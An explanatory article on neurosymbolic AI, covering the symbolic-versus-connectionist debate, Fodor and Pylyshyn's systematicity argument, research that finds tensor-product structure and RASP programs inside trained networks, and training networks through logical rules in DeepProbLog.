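# Integrated connectionist-symbolic systems and whether advanced AI needs non-symbolic grounding

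## What are symbolic and connectionist systems, and why combine them?

An integrated connectionist-symbolic system combines two traditions of artificial intelligence (AI). Symbolic systems apply explicit rules to discrete symbols, such as words or logical formulas, according to the symbols' form. Connectionist systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections whose numerical weights the network usually learns from data. Researchers used the long name in the 1990s and now speak of neurosymbolic AI, meaning systems in which neural and symbolic parts both contribute substantially. A related dispute about meaning is whether symbols and rules can be enough for an advanced AI, or whether something learned and non-symbolic must connect the symbols to the things they stand for.

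### Rules and weights

Three rules are enough to make a small symbolic system:

1. If X has feathers, X is a bird.
2. If X is a bird, X can fly.
3. If X can fly, X needs a cage with a roof.

When a user enters the fact "Pip has feathers", the program matches it to the first half of rule 1, puts "Pip" in place of X and adds "Pip is a bird" to its store of facts. Rules 2 and 3 then apply in turn, and the program concludes that Pip needs a roof. Anyone can check each step, the rules work for any name, and a fourth rule would take effect as soon as someone typed it in. The derivation doesn't depend on what "feathers" means, so it would run the same way if "G17" replaced the word everywhere.

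If Pip is a penguin, the conclusion is wrong. The designer can add an exception for penguins, but will then need others for ostriches and sparrows with broken wings.

A neural network answers the same question with numbers. For example, a single unit can estimate whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Its inputs are wing size x₁ and body weight x₂, each on a rough scale, and it computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, only wing size affects the output. For a penguin with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2, the output is 0.5, but the right answer is 0. A loss function expresses this error as a single number, which training tries to reduce. With the squared error (y − 0)², the loss is 0.25.

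Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope for a weight is 2 × error × input, which gives 0.5 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 0.95 and −0.2. The output for the penguin falls to 0.075 and the loss to about 0.006. Heaviness now lowers the unit's estimate that an animal can fly, so its estimate for an ostrich drops too, although nobody wrote a rule about ostriches.

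Practical networks contain many layers of such units. Each unit also passes its sum through a nonlinear function, because a stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. An algorithm called backpropagation extends the slope calculation backwards through the layers to every weight.

Large language models and reinforcement learning both recur in this subject. A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that learns from a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes programs and operates other software. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. The trainer has to supply a way to score the results, but not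 the correct action.

### Two hypotheses about intelligence

Newell and Simon (1975) set out the theory behind the symbolic tradition in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds structures of symbols, which are physical patterns, and has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. A structure designates an object if the machine can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The machine can also interpret a structure that designates a process, meaning it can carry out that process. A general-purpose computer comes close to meeting this definition.

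Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that being such a machine is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By this they meant that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence on the scale seen in human action. They offered this as an empirical law, like the germ theory of disease, and accepted that it could be false. The hypothesis is about the architecture of intelligent things, including brains, so it goes beyond the familiar point that a universal computer can run any well-specified computation.

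The main connectionist reply came from Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. It begins with a concession. A novice who applies a physics formula step by step really is following rules, and a symbolic program models that well. Intuition is another matter, and Smolensky put perception, fluent speech and most expert skill under that heading. His subsymbolic hypothesis has three parts:

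- The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one per unit, and equations containing the connection weights govern how it changes.
- A concept such as "bird" corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This is a distributed representation.
- A complete, formal and precise account of the processor is generally available only at the level of the units. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

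One of his examples is a network that learned English past tenses. The network receives the verb "go" as a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and no unit stands for the verb itself.

Symbolic and connectionist researchers disagree over whether an exact account of thought exists at the level of concepts. Each kind of system can simulate the other. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) reviewed results that support this equivalence, and noted that almost all of them prove only that a counterpart exists, without giving a method for finding it. Smolensky had already explained why simulation does not settle the dispute. When a digital computer runs a neural network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights, not for concepts such as birds or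 flying.

The "necessary" half of the physical symbol system hypothesis can be read in two ways. If any symbols will do, then every network on an ordinary computer qualifies, and no AI system built on one could refute the claim. If the symbols must stand for the concepts of the task, large language models seriously challenge the claim, since nobody wrote such symbols into them. They may still have formed something equivalent during training. Whether they have is one of the issues in the long debate over systematicity, the link between being able to think "Mary loves John" and being able to think "John loves Mary".

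Both sides were less dogmatic than later retellings suggest. John McCarthy, a founder of logic-based AI, wrote in his draft reply to Smolensky, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), that a subsymbolic level was "plausible enough to be worth exploring". Smolensky thought it far from clear that networks had the computational power for high-level tasks.

### The case for mixing, and an objection to it

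The engineering case for combining the two was less disputed, because their strengths complemented each other so well. Sperduti, Starita and Goller saw deduction as the strength of symbolic AI, since its calculi are sound and allow long chains of inference, which seemed beyond networks. Networks had the better record at learning from examples, and they have a built-in measure of similarity, the distance between two vectors. In *Hybrid Neural Systems*, Wermter and Sun (2000) credited symbolic representations with easy interpretation, explicit control and the ability to bind variables dynamically, as the bird rules do when they substitute "Pip" for X. They credited neural representations with learning, generalisation and fault tolerance.

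The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that noise or the loss of some units makes a network somewhat less accurate, whereas similar damage to a conventional program typically stops it altogether. Networks also cope better with categories that are hard to define. For example, defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline wrongly excludes albino tigers.

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained their past-tense network on 460 verbs, most of them regular. It learned them in about 200 rounds, producing forms like "broked" during training, as children do. But critics pointed out that it did badly on some regular verbs outside its training set, where the rule "add -ed" always works. Making networks larger has removed much of this weakness, and current language models inflect invented verbs easily. But larger networks are also harder to interpret. A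 reader can see what a weight of −0.2 on heaviness does in a unit with two inputs, but has little hope of identifying a concept from a pattern across thousands of units.

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990), a founder of the field, called the question of which approach to pursue "simply a wrong question" and wrote that "we need integrated systems that can exploit the advantages of both". He thought symbolic programs could search and manage subgoals but lacked the loose, analogical links between things that suggest what to try next. Networks supplied such links but, in his view, had too little structure to parse a sentence or hold intermediate results in a short-term memory.

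Minsky's argument rests on the claim that how similar two things are depends on what you want to do with them. Two armchairs of the same shape but different weights are alike for someone who wants to sit down and very different for someone who has to carry one upstairs. He argued that no single representation can make every useful similarity easy to find, so a capable system needs several, plus a mechanism that switches between them when one gets stuck. Minsky blamed the shortage of such work on a preference for physics-style theories with as few assumptions as possible. He thought biology was a better model, because a brain consists of many specialised parts.

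No experiment supported this diagnosis, and parts of it are now out of date. Modern language models keep long passages of text available while they work, and they parse sentences well. The point about management has held up better, since developers now routinely give these models calculators, search engines and code interpreters.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that logic and neural networks are just two designs in a very large space, and that only good marketing had made them look like the two sides of a debate. Logic is a way to check that manipulating a general statement preserves its truth. A typical neural network has continuous parameters and follows a gradient toward better performance. Many methods are neither, including Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities. Like neural networks, they are parallel and can learn from data, but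 designers can also write them by hand and prove them correct from the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky also mentioned a robot that learned to run with about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation, which its builders understood completely.

Logic programs and neural networks are only two of the possible approaches to AI, so even a thousand failures of one are not evidence for the other. A proposal to combine them may seem like a complete solution only because the proposer has overlooked the other approaches.

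The objection is sound against anyone who argues for hybrids by elimination. It is much weaker against Minsky, who listed about a dozen ways of representing knowledge, only one of which was neural networks. An engineer who needs both reliable deduction and the ability to interpret photographs has a reason to combine a logic program with a network, even if other designs are possible. But that reason is specific to the job, and someone still has to show that the combined system works better than the alternatives.

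### Unified and hybrid designs

By the mid-1990s, a research community had formed around integrating connectionist and symbolic systems. Sun and Alexandre edited *Connectionist-Symbolic Integration: From Unified to Hybrid Approaches* from contributions to a two-day workshop in Montreal in August 1995. The subtitle refers to the two approaches that divided researchers who supported integration.

In a unified design, the symbols and rules exist inside the network. For example, a unit might switch on when its weighted input exceeds 0.5, with a weight of +1 from a "bird" unit and −1 from a "penguin" unit. This unit implements the rule "birds fly unless they are penguins" without a separate rule program. In a hybrid design, the network and the rule program are separate modules. An image network might process a photograph of Pip and output "feathers", and an ordinary program would then apply the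 three rules.

Wermter and Sun added an intermediate class, transformation architectures, which translate knowledge between symbolic and connectionist forms. Besold and colleagues described the full cycle, in which researchers write known rules into a network, train it further on examples, run it to draw conclusions, and then extract readable rules from it.

Hybrids also differ in how closely their modules interact. In a loosely coupled system, one module finishes before the next begins, and information flows one way. If the image network mistakes a penguin for a gull, the rule module cannot send the answer back. Tightly coupled modules share data structures and can influence each other during processing. In some parsers, for example, a network chooses the next action, a symbolic module performs it, and control passes back and forth between them. Wermter and Sun noted that tightly coupled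 systems are harder to control.

The classification in widest use today is newer. Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, proposed six types in a 2020 lecture.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go in and symbols come out; a network does everything in between | A network that translates French into English |
| 2 | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, whose tree search uses networks to evaluate Go positions |
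| 3 | A network turns raw input into symbols for a symbolic reasoner | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge shapes the data on which a network trains | A network that learns integration from problems and solutions produced by algebra software |
| 5 | Logical rules become part of a network's structure or its loss | Logic Tensor Networks, which score how far a network's outputs satisfy logical formulas |
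| 6 | A network is in charge and calls a symbolic reasoner | A language model that writes Python code and passes it to an interpreter |

Type 6 had few convincing examples in 2020 but is now common. Kautz's own work has moved toward Type 6. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* aims to equip large language models with formal reasoning tools, and it lists a 2025 paper by Kautz, "Tools Are All You Need".

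How much of current AI counts as neurosymbolic depends on the definition. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, use a broad one that includes language models with tools and DeepMind's Alpha systems, and they conclude that the approach is not niche. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, require symbolic structures with defined semantics to take a direct part in learning or inference. Under their definition, a model that only looks something up does not qualify, but one that writes a query or program can qualify if an explicit reasoner runs or checks it. Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, sets aside modular systems, arguing that every complex AI system now consists of modules.

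Stricter definitions of "neuro-symbolic" are more useful for judging claims. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the view that larger networks alone will suffice. Their position is meaningful only if the term excludes some systems, but Kautz's type 1 includes every language model.

### Combination, grounding and pre-wiring

A symbolic part takes effort to build and can be wrong, so the case for adding one depends partly on whether it would help more than a larger network or more training data. Mathematics suits the combination because a proof checker can accept or reject the proof steps that a network proposes, as in AlphaProof, but few other domains have such an exact way to check results.

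The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols, such as the word "feathers", could have meaning for the system itself. In the three-rule system, only the human reader connects the word with anything. An image network that reports "feathers" might solve the problem, depending on what it has learned to detect. Some researchers think a system could learn enough of the connection between words and what they refer to from text.

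Pre-wiring means fixing some of a system's structure, weights, drives or rules before it learns from experience. Some pre-wiring is unavoidable because, as Minsky pointed out, even a seemingly neutral network has a built-in assumption about which things are similar. The unsolved problem is how to choose what to fix so that the system still behaves as its designers intended after learning has changed the rest.

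## Can a neural network hold symbolic structure?

A unified design works only if the network itself can hold structured information. A unit for "birds fly unless they are penguins" deals with one fact about one animal. Sentences are harder because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words and differ only in how the words fit together. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks do not explain how minds handle such structure. Researchers still disagree about that argument, but they can now look for the structure inside trained language models.

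### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book might well have such gaps, and know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They called the absence of such gaps systematicity. They thought it extended to thought in general, including that of animals, and were "prepared to bet" that few animals could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

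Their argument has five steps:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts.
2. This pattern is too widespread to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind must explain it.
3. A symbol system explains it. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl in a certain arrangement, a mind that can form it already has what it needs to think that the girl loves John.
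4. A network, as such, does not explain it. Its nodes have connections but no internal parts, so a designer can build a network that has the first thought and lacks the second.
5. A designer can also make a network behave as a symbol system. But then the symbol system explains the pattern, and the network only describes the hardware that runs it.

*Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionist theories. A theory that cannot explain systematic thought is inadequate, but one that explains it by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with its own grammar) is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

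Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered the easy fix of giving the network one feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". They replied that these features would be no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle", so finding one in a network would give no reason to expect the other.

The argument is about explaining systematicity, and is compatible with networks behaving systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could use this language with just a list of the four. But if every speaker had exactly these four sentences, the list would not explain why nobody has only three.

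The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. David Chalmers objected in 1993 that it proves too much. If it applies to all networks, it applies to the brain, and human thought could not be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn had exempted networks that implement a symbol system, so this objection works only if their premises don't justify the exemption. Other critics replied that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a grammar that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

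Goodale and Mascarenhas answer the second objection by pointing out that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, such as a rule that puts John and Mary in different classes, so systematicity is the default for symbols. This is a fair answer for hand-written grammars. But the default for a system that learns is whatever its training tends to produce, which only experiments can determine.

### Binding words to roles

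Smolensky agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. His solution, the tensor product representation, treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026), which Smolensky co-authored, explains this with the sentence "cats chase dogs".

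Suppose that cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. The two words add up to (1, 1) whichever animal does the chasing, so the sum doesn't show which one does. Adding vectors for the roles doesn't help. If subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), all four vectors sum to (2, 2) in both sentences, because addition doesn't pair words with roles.

The tensor product, here also called the outer product, records which filler goes with which role. It multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Cats as subject gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and dogs as object gives one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the grids cell by cell gives the code for the whole sentence.

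| Sentence | Sum of the words | Sum of the outer products | Grid times subject (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), which is cats |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), which is dogs |

The last column shows unbinding, the operation that recovers a filler from the grid. Multiplying each row by the subject vector and adding up the results gives back the subject. Using (0, 1) instead would give the object. Unbinding can be exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

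With these numbers, each cell stands for one pairing, such as cats as subject, but that depends on the choice of vectors. If subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), while "dogs chase cats" has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Every cell is active in both sentences and none belongs to a single pairing, so this is a distributed representation. Multiplying the first grid by (1, 1) and halving the result still gives (1, 0), the vector for cats.

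The scheme avoids the problem with "John as the one who loves" because it uses the same vector for cats in both sentences. A system that can build one sentence therefore has what it needs to build the other. Philosophers still dispute whether the scheme contains symbols in the sense that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but the grid has no separate piece that is the code for cats. A defender of the dilemma can also say that Smolensky just designed a symbol system and implemented it in vectors. It would be more surprising if ordinary networks learned something similar without anyone designing it.

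### Tests of behaviour

Early experiments tested only how networks behaved. In 1994 Robert Hadley proposed grades of difficulty for such tests. Networks had already learned to recognise new sentences made of familiar words, but his "strong systematicity" requires a network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject during training.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their networks did well when the test commands resembled the training commands. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, they mostly failed to combine it with modifiers they knew from other verbs. They also did badly on commands that required longer sequences than any in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a follow-up that year in which networks correctly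 carried out "jump around right" without having seen that phrase in training. These networks still performed very poorly when test commands were longer, or even shorter, than those in training.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni introduced a training method called meta-learning for compositionality, which they said answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which passes information between positions in a text through a mechanism called attention. Every training item was a miniature language of nonsense words. Some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. The network read a few solved examples followed by a new phrase, and had to produce the right discs. The meanings changed from item to item, so memorising them did not help. One word in each test language appeared in the examples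 only on its own, and the new phrase combined it with an operation. Lake and Baroni gave people the same task, reported that the network's results were human-like, and described their best-performing version as perfectly systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on 100 new random phrases, keeping the original examples and trying every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. Its accuracy depended on which colour a word meant, which does not affect whether English speakers understand a sentence. On a phrase very close to one that Lake and Baroni had used, accuracy was 62% when the word seen only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Presenting the examples in random order raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

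The network also depended heavily on the exact range of its training, in which every operation produced between two and eight discs. It could learn a word for "repeat three times" from examples, but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Another version, trained without operations that produced four discs, could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test the new phrases on people, so the comparison with humans is partly a guess, though a safe one for "repeat once".

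Lake and Baroni also gave their task to GPT-4, which scored 58%. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite this score as evidence against the idea that broad training on text would produce the skill the task tests. The evidence is now weak because GPT-4 is a 2023 model and current models are far more capable.

The critics disagree about what would count as an answer. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single such network would not, because they never denied that one could exist. Lake and Baroni's method falls short of this standard because it still fails on several examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas set a higher standard, holding that even perfect behaviour would leave the systematicity unexplained. The lower standard seems more reasonable, because a method that worked reliably would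 explain a good part of it.

### Looking for structure inside networks

McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks come to store structured inputs as tensor products. Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow on a small network that reverses lists of letters:

1. Train the network. Its first half turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its second half turns that vector into Z M Q.
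2. Choose a hypothesis about fillers and roles. The fillers are the letters, and the role of each might be its position from the left, from the right or both.
3. Train a second model to imitate the vector. Its formula is W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b, where ⊗ is the outer product, f and r are vectors for the fillers and roles, and W and b stretch and shift the result. Training can adjust these vectors and numbers but not the form of the equation.
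4. Give the imitation to the second half of the original network and count how often it still produces the right list.

The imitations worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network when the roles counted positions from both ends of the list. Counting from the left alone did badly, so the method doesn't work with every sensible way of describing a list. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks, and the average success rate was 97.3% in one case and above 99% in all the others. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. An imitation that recorded only which letters were present worked well for these networks.

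They then studied seven language models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. A language model computes a vector for every word at every layer. The researchers used the vector at the full stop, the first position at which the model has processed the whole sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the original vectors or the imitations. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar.

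This shows that the models contain the information in roughly the proposed form, but not that they use it, since a separate decoder read it out. The next experiment tested whether one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses such structure in four domains. The model solved arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and changed sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors for the input at every layer with imitations and had the model answer from those. In the best imitation, each word's vector also encoded all the words before it, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". The model's accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

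If the vectors are sums of word-role pairs, it should be possible to edit them like a sentence. Subtracting the code for "Z in third place" from the vector for Q M Z and adding the code for "U in third place" should give the vector for Q M U. The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit like this on GPT-OSS, and on average its answers matched the edited input 90.3% of the time.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
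| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a line of code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

When the researchers edited only a word's own vectors, changing which word occupied a position worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position did not. GPT-OSS apparently spreads information about structure across the vectors of many words.

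These results still allow a possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed, that a network has unrelated codes for cats as subject and cats as object. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the imitating model's training data. The data might omit C in third place, for instance, but include C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If the codes for pairs were unrelated, the model could not work out the missing ones and could do no better than place the leftover letters at random, which is right one time in six when three pairs are missing. The imitations clearly beat chance for almost all the networks, except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one of the small transformers. In most cases, then, the networks combine words and roles by a general method.

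This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce something like symbolic structure. But it has several limits, most of which McCoy and colleagues acknowledge:

- A person has to propose the roles. In the GPT-OSS experiments, a program written for each task parsed the input, so the imitation started with a correct analysis of the sentence or code.
- The method can show that a set of roles is sufficient, but a simpler set might do just as well.
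- It describes the vectors and not how the network computes them. Several other schemes for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of the same equation, so it cannot tell them apart.
- The inputs followed fixed templates, and only one language model went through the tests in all four domains.

The experiment with hidden pairs shows how a network stores familiar combinations, not whether it can handle new ones, because the researchers hid the pairs only from the imitating model. The original networks could learn from them. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often handle new combinations badly. In one earlier study, networks that had met "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes, which would explain how a network can store things compositionally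 and still fail on new combinations.

### Rewriting transformers as programs

A second line of work looks for the procedure a network follows. RASP is a small programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer. Its "select" operation picks out the relevant earlier positions, "aggregate" averages the information from them, and other instructions transform the result at each position. Researchers could already compile RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, going from small transformers trained in the normal way to RASP programs.

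Huang and colleagues' method first translates the whole network into a program that gives identical outputs. This requires replacing layer normalisation, a component that rescales the vectors, with a simpler linear version. The method then deletes every part of the program that makes little difference and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple instructions such as "select the previous position". They counted the resulting program as a success if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

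One network had learned to find the most common letter in a string. Its program has three lines. The first calculates each letter's share of the string, the second scores each letter in proportion to its share, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For "obro", the program predicts "o" because it has the largest share.

Another network copied lists without repeated items, such as 1 3 4 2. At each position, its program records the preceding item. After writing 3, it finds the position that follows a 3 in the list and copies the 4 there. The same rule works for any items and for lists of different lengths. It would fail on a list with two 3s, because two positions would follow a 3.

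The transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 items and then tested on inputs of 51 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network handled the longer inputs. The method turned these networks into short programs but failed on the networks that could not handle longer inputs. In a second set of tasks, networks had to learn which symbols may come next in simple artificial languages. The method succeeded on 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and on none of the three that didn't. As Bakalova (2026) points out, the networks were of similar size, so size does not explain why the ones that generalised were easier to understand.

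Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected this link between general behaviour and readable rules. But the method failed to translate five networks that generalised well into programs, either because they work in a less symbolic way or because it missed their programs. Some of the short programs are also harder to understand than they look, because a single line may contain a learned table or function that a person still has to interpret.

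The main obstacle to translating larger networks is the length of the first translation, which needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. A transformer starts with two variables, one for the items and one for their positions. After one layer with four attention heads, the components that do the selecting, it has 11. Each head in the next layer makes a new variable from each of those, so the number grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most common letter, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to three lines because the task has a very short solution, but even then the researchers had to expand and prune the program in stages to avoid writing it all out.

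Language models have dozens of layers, and much of what they do may have no short solution. Huang and colleagues say in their conference slides that a whole language model probably can't be turned into a short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms. They have not yet tested this.

### Symbols, networks or implementation?

McCoy and colleagues describe three positions. Eliminativists think that successful networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. Implementationalists agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network can match a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues favour the third, Smolensky's "limitivism", the view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them.

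The new evidence counts against the eliminativists. GPT-OSS learned a code for "adjective modifying the object" without being given one, and its answers change in the expected way when researchers edit that code. An account of the model that omitted such structure would leave out something that affects its behaviour.

Choosing between the other two positions is harder. McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits worked 90.3% of the time, while a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. This is weak evidence for limitivism, because some of the failures may come from errors in the imitating model. The full-stop results are more convincing. The decoder had trained on GPT-OSS's real vectors, but it reconstructed complicated sentences correctly 71% of the time from those vectors and 96% of the time from the imitations. Most likely, the model's vectors have a symbolic form with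 added deviations, which the imitation removes. An implementationalist can reply that all hardware is imperfect and that an unreliable calculator still does arithmetic.

That reply works as long as the faults are random. Lake and Baroni's network did worse with yellow than with green and could not repeat a disc nine times. Its rules would not predict either failure, but its training data explains at least the second. Even if the network implements rules, it does not "merely" implement them, because predicting what it will do also requires knowing about its weights and how it acquired them.

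Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that architecture alone doesn't guarantee symbolic structure. The same kinds of network encoded the order of a list when trained to reverse it, but not when trained to sort it. But they seem to have underestimated how often training would produce the structure anyway. That training may depend heavily on symbols, since language models learn from text written by people who already use them, and from far more language than any child hears. Whether the code for "cats" inside a model refers to cats is a separate question.

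## How can a neural network be trained through logical rules?

In a loosely coupled hybrid, the rule program sends nothing back to the network, so the network cannot learn from the mistakes that the rules expose. Researchers have found several ways to send corrections back, which let a network learn to recognise symbols from examples where only the final answer is labelled.

### Learning digits from their sums

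*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming language for training neural networks through logical rules, and the task that has become the standard test of such training. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and the sum of the digits, without labels for the individual images.

The DeepProbLog program for this task has two lines. One declares a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability comes from a neural network. Here the statement is "image X shows digit Y", and the network gives a probability for each of the ten digits. The other is an ordinary rule: the digits in two images add up to Z if the first image shows N1, the second shows N2, and N1 + N2 = Z.

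Suppose the label is 1. Only the digits 0 and 1 can produce that sum, so the program ignores the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the network assigns zero probability to the other digits.

| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The images could be 0 and 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 1 and 0, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. These can't both be true, so the probability of the correct sum is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. It would be 0 if the system assigned the correct sum a probability of 1.

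If the first image's probabilities are a₀ and a₁ and the second's are b₀ and b₁, the loss is −ln(a₀b₁ + a₁b₀). Its slope is −b₁/0.62 = −1.13 for a₀ and −b₀/0.62 = −0.48 for a₁. Raising either would lower the loss, but they have to add up to 1 and the slope for a₀ is steeper, so training shifts probability from the digit 1 to the digit 0. For the second image, the slopes are −0.32 for b₀ and −1.29 for b₁, so training shifts probability towards the digit 1. Backpropagation carries these slopes into the network's weights, as it would with ordinary digit labels. The same network reads both images, so its weights receive the sum of the two corrections.

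If two digit images are labelled only with their sum, a label of 1 doesn't determine which image is the 0. Training on that example strengthens whichever reading the network already gives the higher probability. Other examples supply the missing information, since a sum of 0 requires two 0s and a sum of 18 requires two 9s. Once the network can recognise a 0, a sum of 1 identifies the other digit.

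### The cost of counting

Adding 0.56 and 0.06 is a small case of weighted model counting. A "model" here is a logician's term for an assignment of values that makes a formula true. The general recipe is to list every assignment, discard those that break the rules, and add up the probabilities of the rest:

P = Σ p(c) φ(c)

The sum runs over all assignments c. The network supplies the probability p(c), and φ(c) is 1 if c obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't.

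Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P, a large class of problems about counting solutions. If each of a formula's n yes-or-no variables has probability ½, every assignment has the same weight, so multiplying the weighted count by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. A fast method for weighted counting could therefore count the solutions of any formula and determine whether it has any, which is already a notoriously hard problem. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) illustrates the scale with a 9×9 Sudoku grid, which can be filled in 9⁸¹ ways, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid.

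DeepProbLog reduces the computation needed by compiling the rules into a circuit. For a sum of 1, the formula is "(first is 0 AND second is 1) OR (first is 1 AND second is 0)". Replacing AND with multiplication and OR with addition gives the calculation above. The replacement is valid only if the parts of each AND have no variables in common and the alternatives in each OR exclude each other, so the compiler has to rewrite the formula until both conditions hold. One pass through the circuit gives the probability and another gives all the slopes, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

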